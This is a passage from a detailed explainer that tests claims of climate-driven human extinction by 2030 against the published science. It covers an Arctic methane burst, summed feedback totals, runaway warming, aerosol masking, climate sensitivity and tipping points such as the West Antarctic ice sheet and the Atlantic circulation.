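The amount of methane in the air has been rising again since 2007. The pattern of concentrations around the world points to the tropics and subtropics, although people who expect an Arctic burst often take the rise as its beginning. Fossil fuels and slower removal of methane from the air are other possible causes. Microbes in wetlands, cattle and rubbish dumps make methane with less of the heavier form of carbon than natural gas usually contains, and the methane in the air has been shifting towards the microbial kind. This shift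 alone doesn't rule out the Arctic seabed, because microbes also made much of the methane in its sediments. The growth in wetland emissions that Forster and colleagues cite is consistent with both the shift and the global pattern.

High methane readings in the Arctic are also weaker evidence than they look. Armstrong McKay explains that the region always has more methane than the global average, because most sources are in the northern hemisphere and the chemicals that destroy the gas are scarcer near the poles. Even the exceptional rise in atmospheric methane in 2021, about 18 parts per billion, added only about 50 million tonnes worldwide, a thousandth of the proposed burst.

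In its latest full assessment, the IPCC calls it "very unlikely" (a chance of less than 10%) that methane from hydrates will substantially warm the climate over the next few centuries. It expects hydrates to add no more than 20 parts per billion of methane to the air by 2100, about 1% of the present level. A burst of 50 gigatonnes by 2030 must be much less likely than substantial warming over centuries, but nobody has a sound way to estimate its probability.

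### What if it happened anyway?

Suppose all 50 gigatonnes reached the air tomorrow. One part per million of methane weighs about 2.8 gigatonnes, so the concentration would jump from 1.9 to nearly 20 parts per million. Methane's forcing grows with the square root of its concentration, and a common approximation, with *M* in parts per billion, is:

$$\Delta F \approx 0.036 \times (\sqrt{M} - \sqrt{M_0})$$

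This gives about 3.5 watts per square metre. Scientists fitted such formulas to concentrations of a few parts per million at most, so the result at 20 parts per million is only a rough guide. *An Arctic methane worst-case scenario* (Archer, 2012) used two methods and obtained 2.7 to 3.4 watts for a tenfold increase. Methane also adds ozone and water vapour to the air, which raises this to between 4 and 5. Adding 40% for these effects brings the 3.5 watts to about 4.9, twice the present forcing from carbon dioxide.

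The ocean delays the warming while the methane decays. The table is based on a methane lifetime of 24 years, twice the usual figure, because so much methane would use up the chemicals that destroy it. The temperatures come from a simple calculation with a climate sensitivity of 3°C, in which heat flows into an upper ocean layer and from there into the deep ocean.

| Years after the release | Extra methane left (Gt) | Forcing (W/m²) | Added warming |
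|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 4.8 | 0.5°C |
| 4 | 42 | 4.4 | 1.5°C |
| 10 | 33 | 3.7 | 1.9°C |
| 30 | 14 | 2.0 | 1.2°C |
| 50 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.7°C |
| 74 (the year 2100) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4°C |

With methane's usual lifetime, and without its effects on ozone and water vapour, warming would peak at only about 1.1°C. The carbon dioxide that the methane turns into would add less than 0.1°C, but that warming would last for many centuries.

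Published estimates of the warming differ mainly because researchers assume different release speeds. Armstrong McKay's upper limit for an instant release, ignoring the delay, is 2.6°C. Shakhova's group modelled a release over one to five years and got 1.3°C, while Wadhams and his co-authors spread it over ten years and got 0.6°C.

Arctic News says that Shakhova's group calculated 1.3°C of warming by 2100. The 2008 abstract it quotes gives no temperature, and the figure seems to come from the group's later model, in which warming peaks at 1.3°C soon after the release. Carana thinks 1.3°C is too low because, he says, the methane already in the air causes more warming over ten years than all the carbon dioxide people have emitted since the start of the industrial revolution. But the forcing from the methane added since then is about 0.5 watts per square metre, compared with 2.4 for carbon dioxide.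 He includes 1.1°C from seabed methane in his total for 2026. No such burst has happened, though 1.1°C is a reasonable estimate of the warming one could cause.

McPherson's claim that half of the 50 gigatonnes would deprive humans of habitat within months goes much further. Twenty-five gigatonnes would cause a forcing of about 3 watts per square metre. That much extra heat would take about two and a half years to warm the upper ocean by 1°C, so after six months the world would be about 0.2°C warmer, similar to the warming from a typical El Niño.

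The warming from those 25 gigatonnes would peak about ten years later at a little over 1°C. Added to the present trend, it would bring the world close to 3°C in the late 2030s, roughly what Hausfather expects for 2100 under current policies. Farmers and cities would have a decade to adapt to changes that might otherwise have taken most of a century, and a great many people could die.

Archer considered a worse case than a single burst, in which the Arctic released methane at 100 times its present rate for a century and kept the atmospheric concentration ten times as high throughout. He estimated that this would have about the same effect as 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide and wrote that it "does not suddenly spell the extinction of human life on Earth". People could cause a similar effect by continuing to burn fossil fuels without restraint, and that carbon dioxide would stay in the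 air far longer than the methane.

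## Do the feedbacks add up to ten or eighteen degrees?

The fourth premise is that the feedbacks together add many degrees of warming within years. Sam Carana published the most detailed version on Arctic News, adding up nine items to reach 18.44°C above the pre-industrial level by 2026. That year is almost over. *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) projects that it will average about 1.52°C above 1850–1900 across six datasets, and the figure for ERA5 alone is about 1.6°C. Carana wrote that the warming "could" happen, so its failure to happen doesn't refute him by itself. But most of the items contain mistakes that don't depend on the 2026 temperature.

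### The nine items

| Item | Arctic News | Likely contribution by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming up to 2020 | 2.29°C | about 1.25°C |
| Carbon dioxide added since 2020 | 0.5°C | 0.11°C |
| Other greenhouse gases and "further feedbacks" | 0.35°C | under 0.05°C |
| Lost cooling from sulphate pollution | 1.9°C | about 0.1°C |
| Soot, smoke and other pollutants | 0.6°C | close to zero |
| Loss of Arctic snow and ice | 1.6°C | under 0.05°C |
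| Methane burst from the seabed | 1.1°C | none |
| Extra water vapour | 2.1°C | already in the other items |
| Break-up of low clouds | 8°C | none |
| Total | 18.44°C | about 1.5°C |

The first item is about a degree too high by the usual baseline. Carana argues that people have been warming the climate since 3420 BC and uses a much earlier baseline. That choice doesn't change today's temperature, though when human warming began is a legitimate question for climate historians.

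Carana's figure of 0.5°C for carbon dioxide is nearly five times too high. Six years of emissions at about 40 gigatonnes a year come to 240 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, which warms the world by 0.11°C on the IPCC's best estimate. Carana gets the higher figure partly by arguing that the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide peaks about a decade after its release, so the emissions of the 2010s still had most of their effect to come. By the same reasoning, much of the warming from emissions in the 2020s will arrive after 2026, which roughly offsets the delayed warming from the 2010s.

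The 0.35°C covers methane, nitrous oxide, lightning, wildfires, failing carbon sinks, Antarctic sea ice and an ocean that mixes less. Carana doesn't calculate most of these separately. He defends the total partly by saying it might end up "cancelling out possible over-estimations in other elements", but any over-estimates should be corrected in those elements themselves. Methane in the air rose by about 6% between 2015 and 2025, but that added only about 0.04 watts per square metre, enough for 0.03°C of eventual warming.

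The tally includes another 0.6°C for soot and smoke. The IPCC's central estimate for all the soot that people put into the air is a forcing of about 0.1 watts per square metre, or less than 0.1°C of warming, and smoke also contains pale particles that reflect sunlight. The figure for Arctic ice is based on a forcing several times too large, and the predicted release of methane from the seabed did not happen.

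Two of the items also can't both happen in full in the same six years. Carana gets the 1.9°C for lost sulphate cooling by assuming that industry collapses, but gets the 0.5°C for carbon dioxide by assuming that people keep emitting a lot of it.

### Clouds

Nearly half of the total comes from the breakup of stratocumulus clouds, the low sheets that shade the cooler subtropical oceans. Tapio Schneider and colleagues simulated these clouds in *Possible climate transitions from breakup of stratocumulus decks under greenhouse warming* (2019). The clouds lose heat from their tops, and the chilled air sinks and stirs the layer below, bringing up moisture from the sea that keeps the sheet together. Greenhouse gases above the cloud weaken this cooling. At about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the simulated sheets broke into scattered clouds, and the extra sunlight reaching the sea warmed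 the world by about 8°C, on top of the warming from the carbon dioxide.

The air now contains 427 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Reaching 1,200 would take another 1,650 gigatonnes of carbon in the atmosphere, more than all the soils of the northern permafrost region contain. Carana acknowledges the threshold and notes that temperatures would already have risen a lot by the time the world reached it, but he still adds the 8°C to a total for 2026.

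Other greenhouse gases count too. Together with carbon dioxide, they now have the effect of somewhat over 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and a 50-gigatonne methane burst could briefly raise that to around 1,200. But in the simulation the clouds broke up over an ocean that had already warmed by several degrees. The burst would cause about 2°C of warming at its peak, and most of the methane would be gone before the sea could warm much further.

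The cloud study is a serious warning about very high emissions. Its threshold is uncertain and could be lower, because Schneider and colleagues simulated a small patch of ocean in detail and represented the rest of the climate with simple equations. But nobody has seen these cloud sheets disappear, and without the 8°C the total falls to 10.44°C, close to the ten degrees in the older version that McPherson used in his talks.

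### Counting water vapour twice

Water vapour is the strongest amplifying feedback, and Carana's 2.1°C for it would be reasonable if the other items left it out. The feedback formula shows whether they do:

$$\Delta T = \frac{\Delta T_0}{1 - f}$$

Δ*T*₀ is the initial warming, and *f* is the further warming that each degree causes. In *Runaway Climate* (2026), James Hansen, who led NASA's climate research institute for three decades, puts Δ*T*₀ at 1.2°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. That doubling produces a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre, so each watt per square metre causes about 0.3°C of warming before feedbacks.

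Carana attributes 1.6°C of warming to the loss of Arctic ice and snow, based on a forcing of 2.6 watts per square metre. Without feedbacks, that forcing would cause only about 0.8°C, so his figure must already include the effect of water vapour. The published estimates of warming from a methane burst also include it, because they come from climate models. Carana then adds the 1.6°C to the 1.1°C for methane, calculates how much water vapour 2.7°C of warming would add to the air, and counts its effect again.

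A defender of the sum might object that feedbacks strengthen each other, so adding them one at a time should give too low an answer. They do strengthen each other. Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, give an example. Water vapour and melting snow and ice together have an *f* of about 0.5:

$$\frac{1.2}{1 - 0.5} = 2.4\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

If clouds add another 0.25, the total doubles:

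$$\frac{1.2}{1 - 0.75} = 4.8\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

Clouds provide only a quarter of the total heating in this example. The rest of the increase happens because a warmer world also has more vapour and less ice. With a weaker cloud feedback of 0.1, the total would be 3°C. The right method is to add the fractions and apply the formula once. Adding finished temperatures isn't a cautious alternative, because each one already includes the water vapour feedback, so the sum counts it more than once.

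The formula gives the eventual warming and leaves out how long it takes. Here there is a limit that applies to any list of feedbacks, however long. Warming the air, the land and the upper ocean by 1°C takes about 7.5 watts per square metre for a whole year. For Carana's total to come true, the world had to warm by about 16°C between 2020 and 2026, which needs

$$\frac{7.5 \times 16}{6} = 20 \text{ watts per square metre}$$

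on average, even if no heat escaped to space or sank into the deep ocean. According to Hausfather, the Earth's energy imbalance has averaged around 1.25 watts over the past decade. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, put it at 1.58 watts between January 2025 and March 2026. That increase is alarming in its own right, but it is still less than a tenth of what the sum requires.

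### What a real runaway would take

Warming runs away only if *f* reaches one. Hansen estimates that it is now 0.7 to 0.75, which is at the high end of published estimates but still well below one.

The margin exists because a warmer planet radiates more heat, and satellite measurements show this. Since the early 2000s, the Earth has become slightly darker and now absorbs about 1.7 watts per square metre more sunlight. The greenhouse gases added over 25 years trap about another watt. If the planet radiated no extra heat, its energy imbalance would have grown by about 2.7 watts per square metre, but it has grown by roughly 1.

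Most amplifying feedbacks also run out of material. Hansen describes how real runaways in the Earth's past ended. When the sun was weaker and ice spread towards the tropics, *f* reached one and the planet froze over. Carbon dioxide from volcanoes later melted the ice near the equator, and warming then ran away until too little ice was left to drive it. The last of these episodes was about 600 million years ago, and the sun has since brightened by 6%, which makes another implausible.

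Water vapour is different because the ocean could supply it almost without limit. In a runaway greenhouse, the air becomes so thick with vapour that the surface can no longer get rid of its heat, and the oceans boil away. By standard calculations, such an atmosphere can radiate at most about 280 watts per square metre. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so it would have to absorb roughly 40 more to start a runaway. All the carbon dioxide added since 1750 traps an extra 2.4 watts per square metre.

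A cold layer of the atmosphere also keeps the Earth from losing its water. Air rising into the stratosphere passes through this layer, which is colder than −60°C, and nearly all the moisture freezes out before sunlight can split it and let the hydrogen escape to space. Venus lost its water through such escape, and Hansen expects the Earth to do the same, probably within about 3 billion years, because the sun brightens by about 10% every billion years.

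Hansen has changed his mind about this. In his 2009 book *Storms of My Grandchildren*, he warned that burning all the fossil fuels could set off a runaway. He had relied on a climate model that became more sensitive at high carbon dioxide and broke down at 16 times the normal amount. In *Runaway Climate* he calls that discussion flawed, because the breakdown meant only that some process in the model had gone outside its valid range. A simpler model, built to cope with extreme climates, produced no runaway. He still thinks that burning all the fossil fuels might threaten humanity's existence, but he now uses "runaway" to mean the point after which the loss of ice sheets becomes unavoidable.

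At least one recent preprint disagrees. *Considerations of Earth climate sensitivity based on peculiarities of planetary heat capacity* (2025) describes a runaway greenhouse effect as "still possible" in its subtitle. But its range for climate sensitivity is 2 to 7°C, and even 7°C corresponds to an *f* of 0.83.

### The dispute over climate sensitivity

Long-run warming depends heavily on how close *f* is to one. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) gives the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity as 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The IPCC's very likely range is 2 to 5°C. Hansen and Kharecha put sensitivity at 4.5°C, give or take 1°C, and say they are more than 99% sure that 3°C is too low.

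Their best evidence comes from the last ice age. If one knows how much colder the world was and how large the forcing was, a simple proportion gives the sensitivity. In the early 1980s, researchers thought that the ice age had been about 3.6°C colder, from the remains of tiny sea creatures that they assumed had always lived at the same temperatures. With a forcing of 6 watts per square metre:

$$\frac{3.6}{6} \times 4 = 2.4\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

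Chemical evidence from the sea floor and gases dissolved in old groundwater now indicate about 7°C of cooling in the coldest period. The same proportion gives a sensitivity of 4.7°C. But the sensitivity depends just as much on the forcing, which is harder to measure. If the forcing from the ice sheets, dust and lower greenhouse gases was 8 watts, the sensitivity would be 3.5°C. Jessica Tierney's team, whose ice-age temperatures Hansen relies on, arrived at 3.4°C.

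A second line of evidence is the darkening of the planet. Hansen and Kharecha calculate that melting sea ice and cleaner air can explain only part of the extra 1.7 watts of absorbed sunlight, and they attribute most of it to clouds thinning in response to the warming. That would be a strong feedback, but its strength depends on how much of the change came from cleaner air instead, the point they and their critics disagree on most.

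The warming since 1850 can't settle the question, because pollution has offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases and nobody measured how much. If pollution's cooling effect stayed constant between 1970 and 2005, as the IPCC estimates, a sensitivity of about 3°C fits the temperature record. If the cooling grew by 0.5 watts over that period, 4.5°C fits, and if it grew by 1 watt, 6°C fits.

Hansen's critics have conceded some points but not others. In early 2025, Michael Mann cited a study that found no acceleration in global warming, according to Salon's *A recent report finds climate change is accelerating faster than predicted* (2025). That is hard to maintain after the temperatures of 2026. Mann and Ken Caldeira also pointed out that the observed warming was in line with existing climate models, and that argument has held up better. A comparison on RealClimate put Hansen's projection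 for the coming decades in the middle of the range from those models. Gavin Schmidt has argued on RealClimate that some of the newer models are too sensitive. But a 2025 paper in *Science* by Gunnar Myhre and colleagues, cited in *Analytical insights into the transient climate response* (2026), suggests that the growing energy imbalance may be evidence against models with low sensitivity.

The two camps also disagreed about 2026. Hansen said in the spring that it would be the warmest year on record. Hausfather thought it would more likely be the second warmest, but by November he gave a record a 67% chance. Both expect about 1.7°C in 2027. Hausfather (2026) points out in *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* that his forecast doesn't use climate sensitivity. It combines the past trend with the state of El Niño and still reaches the same number for 2027, so one or two hot years can't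 show which explanation is right. He thinks the years after El Niño and measurements of the energy imbalance will be more informative. His central estimate of sensitivity is about 3.5°C.

*Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) finds that if climate sensitivity is low, scientists could establish its value by the end of the century, but if it is high, even another 80 years of observations wouldn't be enough to determine it efficiently. This is partly because, in the formula, the same increase in *f* adds more to the sensitivity when *f* is already high. Raising *f* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.6°C, whereas raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 2°C.

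The dispute hardly matters to the claim of extinction by 2030. Today's level of carbon dioxide would eventually cause about 1.8°C of warming if climate sensitivity is 3°C, and about 2.8°C if it is 4.5°C. The difference is large enough to change what happens to coasts and harvests, but much of it would take centuries to appear.

### How much warming pollution hides

Aerosol masking is the cooling caused by sulphate particles from burning coal and oil, which reflect sunlight and brighten clouds by giving water more specks to condense on. *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration* (Samset et al., 2025) cites an assessment that aerosols were cooling the world by 0.4°C in 2019. The IPCC's central estimate of aerosol forcing, −1.1 watts per square metre, implies that losing all aerosols would eventually add about 0.85°C.

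Carana's 1.9°C comes from a study that estimated aerosol cooling between 1850 and 2010 at about 2.5°C. That is far above the usual estimates, though closer to Hansen's. If aerosols cool by half a watt per square metre more than the IPCC estimates and climate sensitivity is 4.5°C, losing them all would eventually add about 1.8°C. That loss would require an end to nearly all industrial pollution, and only about half of the warming would come in the first decade.

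McPherson's argument requires much faster warming. He claimed that a 35% cut in industrial activity would warm the planet by 1°C within weeks. To defend this, he said that aerosols fall out of the air within five days according to Hansen, or about six weeks according to other scientists. He added that later research had found the effect to be twice as strong, so a cut of less than 20% might be enough.

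He is right that the particles disappear quickly, since rain washes most sulphate out of the lower air within a week or two. The extra sunlight would therefore arrive soon, but it would still have to heat the ocean. Warming the upper ocean by 1°C in six weeks would take about 65 watts per square metre, more than a quarter of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Losing 35% of the aerosols would add about 0.4 watts per square metre, which would warm the world by less than 0.01°C in six weeks. Some industrial regions would warm more than that because land heats up faster than water.

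A year after McPherson wrote, the pandemic came close to testing his claim directly. In early April 2020, the world's daily carbon dioxide emissions were about 17% lower than a year before, not far from his lower threshold. Andrew Gettelman and colleagues estimated in *Climate Impacts of COVID-19 Induced Emission Changes* (2021) that the warming effect of the cleaner air peaked at 0.29 watts per square metre that spring. Some land areas warmed by as much as 0.3°C, but the effect on the global average peaked at 0.03°C. Global temperatures in April and May 2020 were no further above normal than in January and February.

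Shipping provides a longer test than the lockdowns, because an international rule that took effect in January 2020 cut the sulphur allowed in most ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5% and has stayed in force. Piers Forster and Hausfather calculate that the rule produced a forcing of 0.079 watts per square metre, while Hansen and colleagues think it is at least a few tenths of a watt. Hansen argues that ships release their sulphur into clean ocean air, where a few extra particles brighten the clouds much more than they would over an already polluted city. A new preprint mentioned by Hausfather gives a figure between the two estimates. If the lower estimate is right, the rule will eventually warm the world by about 0.06°C. Even a forcing of 0.5 watts, the highest figure Hansen has suggested, would have added only about 0.2°C by now.

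The largest change has been in East Asia, mainly because China cleaned up its power stations and factories. Samset and colleagues ran eight climate models with a 75% cut in the region's sulphate emissions and found 0.07 ± 0.05°C of warming. Bernstein (2025), in *Cleaner East Asian air unmasks a much hotter planet*, puts the effect at about 0.05°C per decade since 2010, enough to explain most of the acceleration in global warming over that period. The masking is real and its loss is already noticeable, but the loss is gradual. McPherson's figure is more than ten times Samset's estimate, for a much smaller cut.

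What he calls a paradox is based on a real problem. When a coal plant closes, its cooling particles are gone within weeks, but its carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Losing the particles warms the planet only once, though. At the present rate of human-caused warming, carrying on as before adds 0.4°C in about 15 years and 0.85°C in about 30, and the warming continues after that. Governments can also cut methane, which cools the planet within a decade or two and offsets part of the lost cooling.

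### Hallam's sum for 2065

Roger Hallam, a British activist who helped to found Extinction Rebellion, has made a more careful calculation than Carana's, with slower warming. His *Why The Human Race is Going Extinct this Century* starts from 1.5°C in 2025 and goes forward a decade at a time, so that each decade's warming can strengthen the feedbacks in the next. He assumes that a permanent recession halves human emissions after 2035 and halves them again after 2045. His calculation still reaches nearly 5°C by 2065.

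| Decade | Emissions, delayed warming and cleaner air | Forest fires | Permafrost | Weaker carbon sinks | Ice loss | Warming at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–35 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.21°C |
| 2035–45 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 3.18°C |
| 2045–55 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4.07°C |
| 2055–65 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4.86°C |

Hallam believes that passing 5°C would make extinction certain, because ocean plankton would die and stop replacing the world's oxygen. He says the oxygen would take centuries to run down, which doesn't fit the title of his essay.

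The fires matter most by the end. Hallam assumes that Canada's record fire season, which he dates to 2024 although it was in 2023, released as much carbon as the United States does in a year, and takes this to be 7.5 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide. Satellite estimates for those fires are around 2.4 gigatonnes. He then has emissions from fires double every decade. He gives no evidence for that rate, and the result changes a great deal if one replaces it:

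| Change to the assumptions | Warming in 2065 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.86°C |
| Fires triple each decade | 5.86°C |
| Fires stay at their first-decade level | 4.42°C |
| The same, and ice loss adds 0.2°C once | 3.92°C |
| The same, and no delayed warming from past emissions | 3.62°C |

Ice loss appears in all four decades and adds up to 0.7°C. That is more than the 0.55°C of warming that Pistone and colleagues' forcing estimate implies if all Arctic sea ice disappeared in every sunlit month. Hallam also includes the Antarctic, but he assumes a similar effect there without a separate estimate. He is right that delayed warming would continue if greenhouse gases stayed at their present concentrations. If emissions stopped, though, the ocean would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, and the IPCC expects this to roughly cancel the delayed warming.

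Doubling also can't continue for long, since forests are finite. Hallam counts three more decades after 2065, and if the fires kept doubling until 2095, they would cause 2.56°C of warming in the last decade alone. By his own conversion, that would take about 700 gigatonnes of carbon, which is more than the roughly 450 contained in all the plants on land.

That conversion is too high. He equates ten years of human emissions, or 400 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, with 0.4°C of warming, while the IPCC's estimate gives 0.18°C. His 0.4°C is the recent warming rate, which also reflects methane, cleaner air, melting ice and a strong El Niño. He then adds cleaner air and melting ice separately, so he counts them twice. He does something similar in a later essay, *Good News*, where he equates the extra 1.7 watts of absorbed sunlight with another 138 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Much of that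 extra absorption is a response to warming, and the warming it has caused so far is already in the temperature record.

Hallam argues, in reply to objections like these, that when lives are at stake a cautious analyst should take bad possibilities seriously even on weak evidence, as an engineer would with a possible fault in an aircraft. That is a good reason to study high-end cases and spend money on avoiding them. It doesn't make them the most likely outcome, yet he calls extinction this century "the main scenario". He admits that he isn't sure about all the assumptions and asks readers to improve the numbers.

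With the IPCC's conversion, the 800 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide that people emit in his scenario between 2025 and 2065 would add about 0.36°C. If we keep his starting point of 1.5°C and his full 0.5°C for cleaner air, and allow 0.1°C for permafrost and northern fires, warming would reach about 2.5°C in 2065.

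## What the tipping-point evidence says about thresholds and speeds

The estimates so far are based on fairly smooth warming, so someone who expects extinction by 2030 could object that they leave out sudden jumps in the climate. Researchers who study tipping points think the world may already have crossed some thresholds and could cross others within a decade or two. But most of the resulting changes would take decades to thousands of years, and the fastest large ones within reach would cool the planet.

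### Three dates for each element

A tipping point involves three dates: when the world crosses the threshold, when the resulting change is complete, and when people feel the effects. These can be thousands of years apart for an ice sheet, but news reports about tipping points often confuse them.

Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, produced the thresholds most researchers now use. They reviewed studies of past climates, recent observations and models, then used their own judgement to set a best estimate and a range for each element's threshold. They call tipping "possible" once warming passes the low end of the range and "likely" once it passes the best estimate. Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues (2025), in *Status of Earth system tipping points*, revised some of the numbers for the Global Tipping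 Points Report, an international assessment with 160 authors. The table also includes a lower threshold for the Atlantic circulation from Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, a summary of the same report.

| Element | Threshold in 2022 (range) | Threshold in 2025 | Time the change takes (range) | Effect on global temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water corals | 1.5°C (1–2) | 1.2°C (1–1.5) | 10 years | negligible |
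| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3) | range now 0.8–3.4°C | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | +0.13°C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3) | 0.5°C suggested as a safe limit | 2,000 years (500–13,000) | +0.05°C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4–8) | about 2°C | 50 years (15–300) | −0.5°C |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2–6) | low end now 1.5°C | 100 years (50–200) | +0.1 to 0.2°C |

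Long-term warming is now 1.4 to 1.5°C and should be about 1.6°C at the end of 2030. That is above the best estimates of the thresholds for the corals and both ice sheets, so the world will probably have crossed several tipping points by then. On current trends, warming will reach 2°C in the mid-2040s, when a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would become likely according to the newer estimate.

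The last column is the biggest difficulty for the extinction argument. The 2022 list has nine "core" elements that affect the whole planet, and seven of them would add heat. If all seven tipped completely, they would add about 2°C by the high estimates. More than half of that would come from two elements with thresholds far above current warming: the Arctic's winter sea ice, at a best estimate of 6.3°C, and the main East Antarctic ice sheet, at 7.5°C, which would take at least 10,000 years to melt. Most of the rest would come from the Amazon and from a sudden collapse of permafrost, which, according to the 2025 update, is not expected to happen across the whole Arctic at once.

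With corals, all three dates fall close together. Marine heatwaves cause bleaching, in which corals expel the algae that live inside them and provide much of their food. If another heatwave comes before they recover, many die, and seaweed can take over the reef. In the global bleaching event that began in 2023, 84% of the world's warm-water corals had experienced enough heat to bleach them by April 2025, according to Armstrong McKay and colleagues. The figure for the previous global event, in 2014–17, was 66%.

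Some researchers think that forecasts of coral loss are too pessimistic. One review found that scientists most often cite the simplest models, which tend to predict the largest losses. In laboratory tests, some species seem able to adapt to the warming allowed by the Paris Agreement, though nobody has confirmed this on real reefs. Global Tipping Points says that hundreds of millions of people depend on reefs for their livelihoods. But the death of corals doesn't heat the planet, and it may even help the ocean take up slightly more carbon dioxide, because corals release some of the gas when they build their skeletons.

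### West Antarctica, from threshold to sea level

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres, and most of it rests on ground below sea level. Its glaciers slide outwards to the grounding line, where the water is deep enough to float them off the ground.

In much of West Antarctica, the ground under the ice slopes downwards inland. When warm seawater melts the ice from below, the grounding line, where the ice starts to float, retreats into deeper places where the ice is thicker. Thicker ice flows into the sea faster, which thins the glacier and makes the line retreat again. Beyond a certain point, the retreat continues without further warming until the line reaches a ridge or rising ground.

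Researchers disagree about whether part of the ice sheet has already passed that point. Armstrong McKay and colleagues cite one modelling study suggesting that glaciers flowing into the Amundsen Sea may have passed it, and another finding that they hadn't. Ice loss from that region alone could raise the sea by more than a metre, according to *Domino Effects in the Earth System* (Wiedermann, Winkelmann and colleagues, 2019). When the 2022 list came out, the grounding line of Thwaites, the glacier that worries researchers most, was about 30 kilometres from an underwater ridge and retreating by about a kilometre a year. At that speed it would reach the ridge in the early 2050s. Losing Thwaites could then destabilise much of the ice sheet.

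The speed of the collapse matters more to people on the coast than the date of the threshold. Dividing 5 metres by the estimated times gives an average rate:

| Case | Rise from West Antarctica | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse takes 13,000 years | 5 m | 4 cm per century |
| Collapse takes 2,000 years (best estimate) | 5 m | 25 cm per century |
| Collapse takes 500 years | 5 m | 1 m per century |
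| Highest result from 16 ice models, high emissions | 4.4 m by 2300 | about 2 m per century after 2100 |

The last case would be catastrophic for nearly every port in the world. But even if the sea began rising that fast tomorrow, it would be only about 8 centimetres higher at the end of 2030. At the current rate, from all causes, it will rise by about 2 centimetres.

The ice might collapse faster than most of these models project. Floating shelves hold back many Antarctic glaciers. If a shelf breaks up, it may leave a cliff so tall that it collapses under its own weight and exposes another cliff behind it. Nobody has seen this happen in Antarctica. A study with three ice models found West Antarctica less vulnerable to this kind of collapse than scientists had thought, and ice-core data suggest that one large shelf survived a warm period about 125,000 years ago. But a study still under review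 argues that models underestimate cliff collapse because they leave out factors such as differences in ice thickness.

James Hansen has proposed the fastest sea-level rise of any prominent climate scientist. He and his colleagues argued in 2016 that ice loss might grow exponentially. The sea would rise by several metres in about 50 years if the loss doubled every 10 years, or in about 100 years if it doubled every 20. Most of the rise would come near the end of that period, so even this forecast implies little extra flooding by 2030.

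Ice sheets respond so slowly that crossing their threshold doesn't always lead to collapse. Armstrong McKay and colleagues think that Greenland and West Antarctica might survive if warming returned below 1.5°C soon enough, probably within decades. That would require removing a great deal of carbon dioxide from the air. If the ice does collapse, Wiedermann and colleagues expect the worst effects to come after the lifetimes of our grandchildren's generation. Many coastal towns will flood more often well before then.

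Greenland's ice would raise the sea by about 7 metres if it all melted. Estimates of the warming threshold for its collapse are 1.5, 1.6, 2.7 and 3.2 to 3.4°C. One detailed model had no threshold for complete collapse, but some of the ice in it was lost permanently once warming passed about 2 to 2.5°C. Greenland lost about 196 cubic kilometres of ice a year between 2010 and 2022, which raised the sea by roughly half a millimetre a year. At that rate the whole ice sheet would last another 14,000 years. The shortest estimate for its collapse is about 1,000 years, which would raise the sea by an average of 70 centimetres per century.

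### When could the Atlantic circulation collapse?

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm surface water northwards. Some of the water evaporates on the way, leaving the rest saltier. In the seas around Greenland, this salty water cools, becomes dense enough to sink and returns south at depth. The current therefore helps maintain itself by bringing in the salt that makes the water sink.

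Rain, river water and melting ice weaken the circulation by making the surface water less salty and therefore lighter. When the circulation slows, it brings less salt, so less water sinks and the circulation slows further. The speed of warming may matter as well as the amount. Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks*, explain that rapid warming could shut down the circulation at a lower temperature than slow warming would.

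The 2022 threshold of 4°C was little more than an educated guess, with a range of 1.4 to 8°C. Only two models in an older set of climate simulations had produced a collapse. The circulation stopped in three runs of one model, at 1.4 to 1.9°C, and in two runs of the other, at 2.2 to 2.5°C. It declined gradually in the rest. But models may underestimate the risk of collapse, because many make the circulation unrealistically stable and they leave out the fresh water from Greenland's rapid melting.

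In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used about 150 years of sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland to estimate when the Atlantic overturning circulation would begin to collapse. A system that is losing stability usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and they found signs of this in the temperature record. By extending the trend, they estimated that the collapse would start around 2057, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. This range includes 2030, so the study is some of the best published evidence for expecting a major tipping event by then.

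Their date depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. The next year, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues did the same kind of calculation with other plausible assumptions and datasets, and got dates between 2050 and 8065. Temperatures south of Greenland are also only an indirect measure of the circulation. Instruments have measured it directly and continuously only since 2004, too short a time to distinguish a long decline from natural ups and downs.

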